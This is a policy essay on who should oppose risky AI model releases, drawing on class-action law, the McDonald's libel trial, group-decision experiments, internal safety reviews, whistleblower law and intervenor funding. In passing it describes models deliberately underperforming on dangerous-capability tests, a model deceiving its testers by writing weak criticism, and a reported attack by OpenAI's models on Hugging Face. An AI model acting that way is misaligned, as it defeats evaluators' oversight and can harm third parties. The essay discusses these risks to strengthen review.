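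That leaves governments and campaign groups, which exist partly to make people heard. They weaken the fourth premise but don't remove it. The UK's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards but had no right to test the repair. Developers can ignore what a campaign group publishes. To sue, the group needs standing, a legally recognised interest in the dispute. Governments could change this premise by passing a law, but a law can't make 50 million people pay close attention to a one-in-a-million risk.

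The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form than its premises suggest. Someone will often object to a dangerous release, but objectors will tend to speak up late, lack the evidence, and focus on whatever subject interests them.

### Who is affected?

A model available on the internet can harm or help people almost anywhere, so "affected" could mean everyone alive. Representing everyone is hard because people want different things.

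If someone uses an American company's model to attack a clinic in Peru, the clinic's patients cannot vote for the politicians who regulate that company. The argument that governments speak for the public is therefore weakest for these patients. They share American patients' interest in having the model refuse to help attackers, so one representative could argue that point for both groups. But their interests may diverge over the remedy. If the developer gives its best defensive tools only to organisations it has vetted, a foreign clinic without American contacts may wait longest for them.

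Future people cannot be told that someone is representing them. The proposed class in *Amchem* included workers who had breathed asbestos but were not ill, some of whom did not know that they had breathed it, as well as the workers' future spouses and children. The Supreme Court doubted that any notice could ever reach "legions so unselfconscious and amorphous". People who do not yet exist also cannot correct a representative who misjudges what they want, so the representative should claim little on their behalf. It is reasonable to say that they would not want an irreversible catastrophe, but much less reasonable to say which of two cybersecurity safeguards they would prefer.

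Patients who would lose from a delay are the hardest case for anyone who equates representation with opposition. If a model would speed up the search for a drug, delaying its release by three months could mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Each patient has a small and uncertain stake, few know that the release matters to them, and nobody is required to hear them. A small firm that could use the model to find flaws in its own network is in much the same position. The argument from diffuse interests applies to these patients and firms as much as to the victims of an attack, but they would argue for release.

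There may be many such people. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31 per cent said they were worried about generative AI and 17 per cent pessimistic, while 27 per cent were optimistic and 11 per cent excited, a total of 48 per cent negative and 38 per cent positive. Respondents were widely enthusiastic about the effects on science and health care, but concerned about jobs and national security. The survey is old and asked about the technology in general, so it doesn't show what people would think of a particular release, but it also doesn't support an advocate who assumes that the public is opposed.

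The developer also wants to release the model, so the patients already have a powerful advocate to some extent. That is a good reason to fund the other side first. But the developer's interests only partly overlap with the patients'. It may prefer to serve large corporate customers first, or to block medical questions because a strict filter is cheaper than a precise one. On those points, the patients and the small firm are as unrepresented as anyone else.

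### Loyalty: *Hansberry v. Lee*

American courts have had to decide when one person may speak for others who are absent. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). In *The Story of Hansberry*, Tidmarsh (2004) treats the case as the foundation of modern class actions.

About 500 landowners in Chicago had reportedly agreed that no Black person could buy, rent or occupy their land. The agreement took effect only if the owners of 95 per cent of the frontage signed it. One landowner sued to enforce it on behalf of herself and others in her position. Both sides accepted that enough owners had signed, and the court enforced the agreement. The Hansberrys, a Black family, later acquired land in the area, and other owners sued to remove them. In this second suit, the trial court found that the owners of only about 54 per cent of the frontage had signed. The Illinois courts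 still held that the Hansberrys could not raise the point, because they belonged to the class of owners on whose behalf the first landowner had sued.

The family's supposed representative was a woman who had gone to court to keep Black people out. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that people who want to enforce an agreement cannot represent people who want to resist it, even if the agreement covers both groups' land. A court may bind absent people only if the procedure fairly protects their interests.

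*Amchem* extended the point to people who are nominally on the same side. Workers who were already ill wanted generous immediate payments, while workers who might fall ill later wanted a large fund that kept up with inflation. The same representatives negotiated for both groups, and the US Supreme Court found that this gave no structural assurance of fair representation. It quoted another court's view that each subgroup needs representatives who understand that they act for that subgroup alone.

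For AI, this suggests choosing representatives for specific interests rather than for "the public". One person could argue for the possible victims of a cyberattack and another for patients waiting for a drug. Each would say openly whom they represent, and the decider would have to weigh those interests against each other. But ten representatives would take longer to hear than one, and a developer could use their disagreements as an excuse to do what it had planned. A separate representative is worth having only where interests conflict over the decision.

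### Equality of arms: the McDonald's libel trial

A loyal representative can still be outmatched. The legal principle of equality of arms requires that each side have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. The facts of *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2005, illustrate such a disadvantage.

In 1986 London Greenpeace, a small campaign group unconnected to Greenpeace International, began distributing a leaflet titled "What's wrong with McDonald's?". McDonald's hired seven private investigators to infiltrate the group, and in 1990 it sued five people for libel. Three apologised. The other two were Helen Steel, who at times worked part-time in a bar for about £65 a week, and David Morris, an unemployed single father. Legal aid did not cover libel, so they defended themselves, with occasional free help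 from lawyers and about £40,000 in donations. McDonald's had experienced libel barristers throughout. A minister later told the House of Lords that the company had spent an estimated £10 million to win £40,000 (Hansard, 2005).

The trial lasted 313 court days, longer than any other in English history, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. A daily transcript cost about £750. McDonald's paid for it and at first gave the defendants free copies, but stopped when they refused to promise to use them only for the trial. The defendants then bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks late, which they said hampered their questioning of witnesses. Before the trial they had asked for the private investigators' notes, and McDonald's had replied that there were none. The notes came to light during the trial, and almost two years after it began the judge ordered the company to hand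 over parts of them. The defendants also made mistakes that a lawyer would probably have prevented, such as dropping six of their seven grounds for one appeal because they wrongly believed they could raise them again later.

The judge found that the leaflet was wrong to blame McDonald's for starvation in poor countries and for destroying rainforest, but right that the company exploited children through its advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals it used. After an appeal, Steel owed £36,000 and Morris £40,000.

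The European Court ruled that the United Kingdom had denied the pair a fair hearing by refusing them legal aid. It considered how much they stood to lose, how complex the case was, and how well they could represent themselves. It did not require total equality and accepted that a state may limit what it spends on legal aid. The British government had reasonably argued that the two had done remarkably well and that the judges had gone out of their way to help them. The Court agreed that they were articulate and resourceful, but held that neither volunteers nor a helpful judge could replace "competent and sustained representation" by an experienced lawyer. The ruling is a reason to doubt that it is enough for a company's safety committee to think of the objections to a release itself, however fair-minded its members are.

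The Court said that with lawyers the pair might have won some of the procedural disputes. It did not have to find that lawyers would have changed the verdict. It contrasted the case with an earlier one in which it had not required legal aid, where an experienced journalist had defended one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks. A fair hearing therefore requires more help when the dispute is larger. A single expert might be able to contest one safeguard, but contesting a safety case of several hundred pages takes a team.

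### A five-part test

Neither ruling binds an AI company, because the right to a fair hearing applies to courts and *Hansberry* limits what American states may do to people absent from a lawsuit. The rulings are useful here because the judges had to distinguish a real chance to argue from a merely formal one. Their answers, with one addition, give five questions to ask about anyone who claims to represent the people affected by a release.

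- Competence: can the representative understand the safety case, find its faults and explain them to the decider?
- Resources: does the representative have the money, staff and time to do this before the decision?
- Access: can the representative see the evidence the developer relies on, and the evidence it would rather not discuss?
- Loyalty: does the representative act for an identified group, without interests that conflict with that group's?
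- Answer: does the decider have to respond to the argument with reasons?

American judges already ask some of these questions when they appoint lawyers for a class action. According to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 23*, they consider a lawyer's experience and knowledge of the law, and the resources the lawyer will commit. Access needs its own question because more money would not have helped the defendants in the McDonald's trial to read investigators' notes that McDonald's said did not exist. The power to obtain an answer is an addition to the judges' criteria. Courts take that power for granted because a judge has to decide the case and normally explain why, as the judge in the McDonald's trial did in 762 pages. An AI company can leave even an excellent objection unanswered.

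The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro were competent, but they had about four person-months, worked from a published paper, represented no particular group, and had no right to a reply. The AI Security Institute was also competent, but could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5 or demand a response. An employee on a safety team is competent and has access, but depends on the developer for resources and has divided loyalties.

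Strength on one question does not make up for failure on another. A well-funded expert without access may spend months attacking a version of the system the company has already changed. A loyal campaigner who doesn't understand the tests is easy to dismiss. The standard for each question is still the European Court's modest one, so an evaluator's budget need not match the developer's as long as the gap does not seriously weaken the evaluator's argument.

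### Holding self-appointed representatives to account

The researchers and campaigners who speak for the public about AI shouldn't be ignored just because they are unelected, since the people at risk have no practical way to hold an election. In a class action, too, the person who sues on behalf of the class usually appoints herself, and a court then checks whether she represents it adequately.

Under the federal rule on class actions, as printed in a *Statutory Appendix* (2018), the judge must find that the representative "will fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class". In most suits for damages, members must receive notice and may leave the class. The judge can divide the class into subclasses, ask members whether they consider the representation fair, and impose conditions on the representative. A settlement that would bind the members requires notice, a hearing and the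 judge's approval. Any member may object to the settlement, and the parties must disclose any side agreement.

Much of this would apply to a release decision. A critic could state whom she represents, which of them are known to disagree with her, and who pays her. Her funding matters because, as Newman and colleagues note, leading developers provide nearly all the money for some cross-industry safety initiatives. A patients' association could publicly disown a critic who claimed to act for its members, and ask to put its own case. However, its members could not leave the class in the sense that matters most, because nobody can opt out of an attack on their hospital, so their right to object has to make up for that.

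The rule on side agreements is the most worth copying. A critic who depends on a developer for access has a motive to drop an awkward objection in return for a small concession or an invitation to review the next model. In *Amchem*, the Supreme Court warned that when both sides want a settlement, the judge has to assess it without an adversarial investigation. Whoever decides on the release would be in the same position if the critic and the developer had already made a deal. The critic should therefore have to publish the objections she withdrew and what she received for withdrawing them.

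She should also have to be accurate. The European Court of Human Rights recognised a strong public interest in letting small campaign groups contribute to debate, and said that a leaflet may exaggerate a little. But it held that campaigners, like journalists, must act in good faith and provide accurate and reliable information. London Greenpeace was right about the animals and children, but its false claims about rainforest and starvation did nothing to help them. A developer's lawyers would similarly start with the weakest claim in a counter-case and use it to discredit the rest.

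Someone has to apply all these checks. In a class action, a judge with no stake in the result does this, but release decisions have no equivalent. If the developer decides which critics are adequate, it can choose one it expects to beat. Letting the critics decide would mean they judge themselves, which is what they object to the developer doing.

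## Who should oppose: assigned critics or sincere dissenters

People oppose a release for different reasons. An assigned critic, or devil's advocate, argues against it because someone gave her the job, whatever she privately thinks. A sincere dissenter believes the release is wrong and says so without being asked. An interested opponent stands to lose from the release. This could be a hospital, or a rival developer who wants the launch delayed.

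They also differ in what they know and what they risk. A dissenting employee may have seen the test results, but she can lose her job, and sometimes more, for objecting. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An assigned critic inside the company can see the same evidence at much less risk, since her employer pays her to object, but she may not care whether she wins. An interested opponent cares a great deal and has no job at the company to lose, but he usually sees only the published documents. His stake also gives the decision-maker a reason, sometimes a fair one, to discount what he says. A rival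 developer may know exactly where a model is weak but be unsuited to represent hospital patients.

Assigning a critic is the easy option for a company, because it takes only a memo. Psychologists and management researchers have studied for decades whether assigned critics work as well as sincere dissenters.

### Experiments on groups that argue

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students work on a business case in one of three ways. In the consensus groups, members talked until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a recommendation and the other half criticised it, without having to propose an alternative. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members drew up a recommendation, the other half had to write a rival one based on opposite assumptions, and the two halves then debated.

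The groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at exposing the assumptions behind a plan. This is relevant to choosing between a modest counter-case, which only criticises the developer's argument, and a stronger one, which argues for the opposite conclusion. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again. An executive who tries adversarial review once might well drop it because the meetings were unpleasant, even if it improved the decision.

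Schwenk (1990) pooled the experiments published by then in a meta-analysis. In many of them, decision-makers in the baseline condition received an expert's plan and no criticism of it. Devil's advocacy did better than this baseline, so assigned criticism is better than none, at least in the laboratory. Schwenk found no general advantage for dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone openly played the devil's advocate (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did, whether the group knew that the advocate disagreed with her assigned position, knew that she agreed with it, or did not know her real opinion. In a companion study published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that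 a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held.

The version in which the advocate agreed with her role complicates the obvious solution of appointing an employee who doubts the release as its official critic. The experiment suggests that the appointment itself would reduce her influence somewhat. Perhaps people listen differently to someone who has chosen to disagree when it would have been easier not to.

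Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real and staged disagreement among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members had privately preferred the same option before they met, and in others one member differed from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The study measured whether groups asked for more information that supported their favourite option than information that might count against it. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because groups that disagreed were less confident.

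#### Why real disagreement helps

A hidden profile is a decision in which no member of the group can find the best option alone, because each holds only part of the evidence for it. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to release a model. All three know the same four facts in favour, and each also knows two facts against that the others don't know, so each arrives in favour. If they pooled what they knew, they would have four facts for release and six against. But a group that already agrees has little reason to go through the evidence, and the six facts may never come up.

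Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a problem of this kind, in which they had to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when every member was wrong at the start, and better still when one member had preferred the best candidate. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense.

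A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong. An engineer who objects to a release for a bad reason may still prompt a colleague to mention a test result that nobody else had seen. The finding also favours dissent from inside the company, since outside critics have no unshared test results to contribute.

#### A language model as the critic

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a large language model play devil's advocate in groups that made decisions with the help of a separate AI recommendation. The model challenged either that recommendation or the majority's opinion, and in some versions it could take part in the discussion. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge better when to rely on it, without much extra work.

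A machine critic costs little to run, doesn't tire and has no career to protect. It could at least produce a first list of defeaters. But it has the devil's advocate's weakness in an extreme form, because everyone knows that nobody sincerely holds its objections. The critic also should not be the model under review or a closely related model, because a model that deceives its testers could also write weak criticism on purpose.

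### What student groups can show about a release decision

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and the participants were often students who would not have to work together afterwards, so dissenters risked little. The experiments can therefore show what happens after someone dissents, but not how often people would dare to. At a company, reluctance to dissent may be the larger problem, and a devil's advocate with modest influence is more useful than a sincere dissenter who keeps quiet.

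Students also have no financial stake in the answer. An executive who has promised investors a September launch starts with a much stronger preference than a student choosing among fictional job candidates. That makes criticism more necessary but probably also less effective. The study of employees and managers shows that the findings are not limited to students, though its participants had no product to launch either.

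An assigned critic benefits from having more time in a real review than in the laboratory. In the experiments, she has a few minutes and the same information as everyone else, so her colleagues' reaction depends heavily on whether they believe she means it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had about four person-months. With that much time, an assigned critic could run a new test. If a trainee brought down a practice hospital network in 40 minutes, the critic's sincerity in ordering the test would matter very little. None of the experiments tested a critic who could gather new evidence over months.

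The experiments are good evidence that a company shouldn't appoint a devil's advocate instead of listening to the staff who already object. They are much weaker evidence about how many bad releases either kind of opponent would prevent.

### The saint-makers and the CIA

The devil's advocate was originally a Catholic Church official, formally called the promoter of the faith, whose office dates from 1587. When supporters proposed someone for sainthood, the promoter wrote objections, such as doubts about the candidate's character or miracles, and the candidate's advocate had to answer them in writing. This process met all three conditions of adversarial review. The Church also kept the office for centuries, so nobody had to find the courage to speak against a popular candidate.

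Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the promoter's role in 1983 and went on to canonise 482 people, far more than any pope before him. The increase is weak evidence that the promoter had been holding the numbers down, because the same reforms also simplified the rest of the procedure and the Pope wanted more saints.

An assigned opponent can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In 1976 the CIA, under its director George H. W. Bush, let teams of outside experts challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. Critics had good reason to want this, since the agency had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known team, usually called Team B, which examined Soviet strategic aims. Its members were already known for taking a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did.

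Team B reported that the agency had underestimated the Soviet threat. The political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn compared the team's claims with later evidence in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). The team had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but still suggested that the navy might have deployed one.

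Someone appointed to prove that an AI model is dangerous could reason in the same way. If the model fails a test of dangerous ability, the critic can say that it underperformed on purpose. Models may do this, so the suspicion is legitimate, but a critic who treats both success and failure as signs of danger learns nothing from the tests. To prevent this, the critic could write down in advance which result would satisfy her. The company could also choose someone with doubts about the release over someone certain that it is wrong. Team B's members were sincere, but their estimates were still wrong.

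### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic has a standing group of this kind, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Alignment is the problem of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Evan Hubinger introduced the team in January 2024 and described its job as red-teaming Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations.

The team's most relevant work is its review of a pilot risk report on the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. The internal team and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report over several rounds of revision and saw evidence that the published version left out. Each wrote a review, which Anthropic published. Both reviewers agreed with Anthropic's risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments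 and evidence for it.

The internal reviewers agreed with their employer, which may make readers doubt their independence. However, METR, an outside organization, reached the same conclusion, and publication lets others check whether the internal review was too lenient. Another concern is that both reviewers had helped improve the report before judging it, and people rarely criticize a text as hard once they have worked on it. But this cooperation had practical benefits. Anthropic says the exercise led it to revise its account of how harm might happen and to change its training to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

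Anthropic did not accept every objection. It listed some possible improvements in an appendix and said that, although more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, it preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. That was reasonable for a report on models already in use, but it means the pilot did not test what would happen if the team told Anthropic, a week before a launch, that the argument for releasing a new model had failed.

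### The dismissals at OpenAI

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had pressed their concerns openly. Wang had helped promote an open letter calling for slower development. Balesni and Korbak wanted companies to preserve the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because monitors can read it for signs of misbehaviour. They had also helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which examined the attack from outside the company.

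The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that had joined METR's investigation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

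#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company says the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and describes a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

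The company has some points in its favour. A model's architecture, its internal design, is one of a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic, which has promised METR access like an employee's, also tells its staff not to share architectures. An employer can't always publish the details of a disciplinary case. OpenAI also says it agrees with the recommendations the three made after leaving.

#### The researchers' account

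Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI gave their contact with outside evaluators as the reason for dismissing them. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but never told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

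Both deny sharing secrets. Balesni sent Greenblatt a proposal for preserving the chain of thought, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. According to the researchers' letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Like the other two, Wang considers the stated reason a pretext.

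#### What the dispute means for other dissenters

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not said which information was involved or who received it, METR declined to comment, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their version. Two earlier dismissals are also disputed. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

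Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, but the fear would be rational even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly, because employees who don't know what the three researchers were fired for can't be sure of avoiding it. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three wrote a letter asking OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do this without revealing anything about the three. According to thezvi, the researchers regard OpenAI's later agreements with four outside assessors as a retreat from an earlier promise of fuller access.

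The case also suggests that an official role does not always protect a critic. Korbak had such a role, at least in dealing with METR, and he says OpenAI dismissed him for how he performed it. To protect someone it assigns to oppose a release, a company would have to write down whom she may talk to and what she may show them, and agree to dismiss her only if she breaches those terms.

### Which dissent the law protects

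American law mostly protects employees who report crimes or other violations, but releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees (Sayidali and colleagues). Some laws extend similar protection to private workers, including a federal statute for railway workers and an Illinois statute for employees generally (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*).

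California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the safety staff of an AI company. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling certain people that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the state's frontier AI act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It therefore leaves out most of the company's staff, as well as contractors and external auditors.

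| Who speaks, and to whom | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety employee to her manager | Yes, if she has reasonable cause |
| A safety employee to California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes, if she has reasonable cause |
| A safety employee to METR or a journalist | Neither is on the statute's list |
| An outside evaluator to the Attorney General | No, because the evaluator is not a covered employee |

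In the OpenAI dispute, the law protects the warnings Korbak says he gave inside the company more readily than his conversations with METR. If an employee in his position sued, she would have to show that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard helps the employee, because a general reference to a breach of trust would be unlikely to meet it. If she won, the court could also order the developer to pay her legal fees.

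Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, requiring death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a person directed a model step by step to shut down a hospital, the attack would seem to fall outside the list, however many patients died. An employee who foresaw such an attack would instead have to find a breach of the act to report.

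Sherry reported in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in 2024 for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must also give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries. But OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning that the model might be critically dangerous, so a quarterly summary could reach the directors after the launch.

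A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to independent contractors and to reports of any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, which would probably include the attack on the hospital. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill is mainly meant to let insiders warn the government, so even if it passes, company rules will probably still determine what an employee may tell an outside evaluator about a model.

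## Paying for and organising the opposition

Anyone who argues against the release of an AI model will need money, as Helen Steel and David Morris did against McDonald's. The people at risk each have too little at stake to provide it. Regulators of electricity and gas have faced a similar problem for half a century. When a utility asks to raise its prices, its lawyers and accountants argue for the increase, but a household that would pay a few dollars more a month has no reason to hire anyone to oppose it.

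Some regulators reimburse outsiders who take part in their hearings. Many American states employ a permanent advocate for utility customers. For AI, researchers have proposed a shared fund that would pay outside assessors, so that no developer pays its own assessors.

### How California pays objectors

Intervenor compensation is payment of an outside party's costs for taking part in a regulatory proceeding. The California Public Utilities Commission, which decides what the state's private utilities may charge, began paying it in 1981. The rules are in sections 1801 to 1812 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which Justia's *Intervenor's Fees And Expenses* (2010) reproduces. A residents' group that wanted to fight a price rise would go through these steps:

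1. **Notice of intent.** Within 30 days of the opening procedural conference, the group tells the commission what it plans to do and gives an itemised estimate of the cost.
2. **Financial hardship.** The group shows that it cannot afford to take part, or that each member's economic interest is small compared with the cost of taking part effectively.
3. **Participation.** It submits evidence, brings expert witnesses and questions the utility's witnesses.
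4. **Claim.** Within 60 days of the final decision, it files a detailed account of its work and spending.
5. **Substantial contribution.** The commission checks whether its decision adopted, at least in part, one of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations.
6. **Award.** The commission has 75 days to rule on the claim, and may not pay more than the market rate for comparable work.
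7. **Payment.** The utility pays within 30 days and recovers the whole sum from its customers within a year.

The second version of the hardship test puts Olson's argument into law. A group can meet it even if its members are comfortably off, as long as none of them would sensibly pay for the whole challenge alone. The last step solves the problem Olson described by making every customer, including those who disagree with the group, pay a tiny share through their bill.

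The fifth step could discourage radical objections. Under the statute's wording, a group that asks the commission to reject a project earns nothing unless the decision adopts some part of its case. In practice the commission has been more generous, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). It once rejected a group's argument but still counted the work as a contribution because the group's point of view had enriched its deliberations. Residents of the Rancho Peñasquitos area of San Diego formed a group to oppose a high-voltage power line. The commission approved the line in 2008 and then awarded the group $461,000 of the $473,000 it had claimed. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay for a serious objection even if the release went ahead.

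The auditor examined the years 2008 to 2012, when the commission ruled on 337 claims and awarded $25.5 million. Of these claims, it refused only six entirely but reduced 80 per cent, for reasons such as excessive hours or high hourly rates. In one price review, a group raised more than 60 issues. The commission estimated that this work benefited customers by $354 million, and paid the group $784,000. In a more recent decision, the commission checked a claim from The Utility Reform Network (TURN) by listing each claimed contribution beside the relevant pages of the original ruling and marking it "Verified". In that case the commission had cut the spending limits of the utility PG&E by more than $1.2 billion.

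These figures measure how much money customers kept, not whether the commission decided well. The utility would say that some of that money was for work the network needed. The commission also has some interest in finding its own programme worthwhile. The auditor found that the awards generally followed the law and that the programme brought a wide variety of interests into the hearings, but did not test whether the hearings reached better decisions.

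The main practical fault is that the money comes late. The commission met its 75-day deadline for 6 per cent of the claims and was more than six months late for 30 per cent. The power line proceeding lasted three years before anyone could file a claim. One environmental group paid for its part with loans that it had to repay from the award, and the lawyer for another community worked unpaid in the hope of one. The delays have continued. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists a claim for almost $600,000, filed in December 2024, that was still with the staff in March 2026. A group without savings or a lawyer willing to wait for payment can hardly use such a scheme.

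### Ontario, Canada and the Federal Trade Commission

*Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector*, a 2016 policy brief from Ivey Business School, explains that Ontario's energy regulator also reimburses intervenors and charges the cost to utilities. The province had no public advocate at the time, and the brief found that large industrial and commercial organisations dominated the representation of consumers. Reimbursing intervenors therefore does not guarantee that households will have a voice, since a factory owner with a large electricity bill would take part even without reimbursement.

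Canada's federal government offers participant funding for assessments of projects such as mines and pipelines. People apply near the start, and the grant does not depend on whether any of their arguments succeed. This suits a group without savings, but officials have to choose whom to fund before they can judge the quality of the work.

The clearest warning comes from a programme run by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. In 1975 the FTC became the first major federal regulator with explicit legal authority to pay people for taking part in its proceedings. Congress allowed it to cover the costs of lawyers, expert witnesses and other contributors when it was writing rules for an industry. The agency had not asked for this power and had little experience with it. By 1979 the programme was at the centre of a bitter political fight, because businesses saw it as a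 subsidy for people who wanted more regulation.

They had some evidence. Reason's *Kept Critics* (1981), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, reports that supporters of more regulation received 95 per cent of the money between November 1978 and May 1979. Part of this imbalance was to be expected, because a company facing a new rule can usually pay its own lawyers, and a fund for people who can't will tend to support the other side. But the FTC was proposing the rules itself. Whatever its motives, it was choosing and paying people who told it to go ahead, and nobody could easily show that it had chosen them for the quality of their evidence. This criticism applies less to California's commission, which usually rules on requests from utilities.

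The law professor Barry Boyer studied four years of the programme for a federal advisory body, using a survey of witnesses and the agency's internal documents. Boyer (1981) concluded in *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings* that much of the criticism arose from the agency's limited resources and from a conflict between "technocratic" and "democratic" aims in the statute. The technocratic aim favours hiring an expert who can find the error in a technical study, while the democratic aim favours people whom the agency would not otherwise hear, whether or not they can read the study. Congress had not said how to balance the two, and Boyer found it impossible to determine whether the programme had succeeded. A fund for opponents of AI releases would face the same choice between an engineer who can find flaws in a safety case and a patients' association that can explain how a hospital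 shutdown would affect patients.

The evidence on the FTC thus shows who received money and what people thought of the funding, but includes no reliable measure of whether the rules improved. Congress settled the matter politically, amending the agency's power to pay participants in 1980. Testimony published by the federal energy regulator, FERC (2021), describes how the wider movement to fund consumer participation faded as quickly as it had begun, and Congress never adopted a general policy. Some agencies had objected in principle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused in 1976 to set up a programme without clear instructions from Congress, because public money would support private opinions that no elected official controlled.

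### A permanent advocate

A public advocate is a permanent, publicly funded office that argues for a group before a regulator. Thirty-three American states have created one for utility customers since the early 1970s, according to *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013). The governor or attorney general usually appoints its head. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. The office has a right to see everything the utility files with the regulator, and it can call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts.

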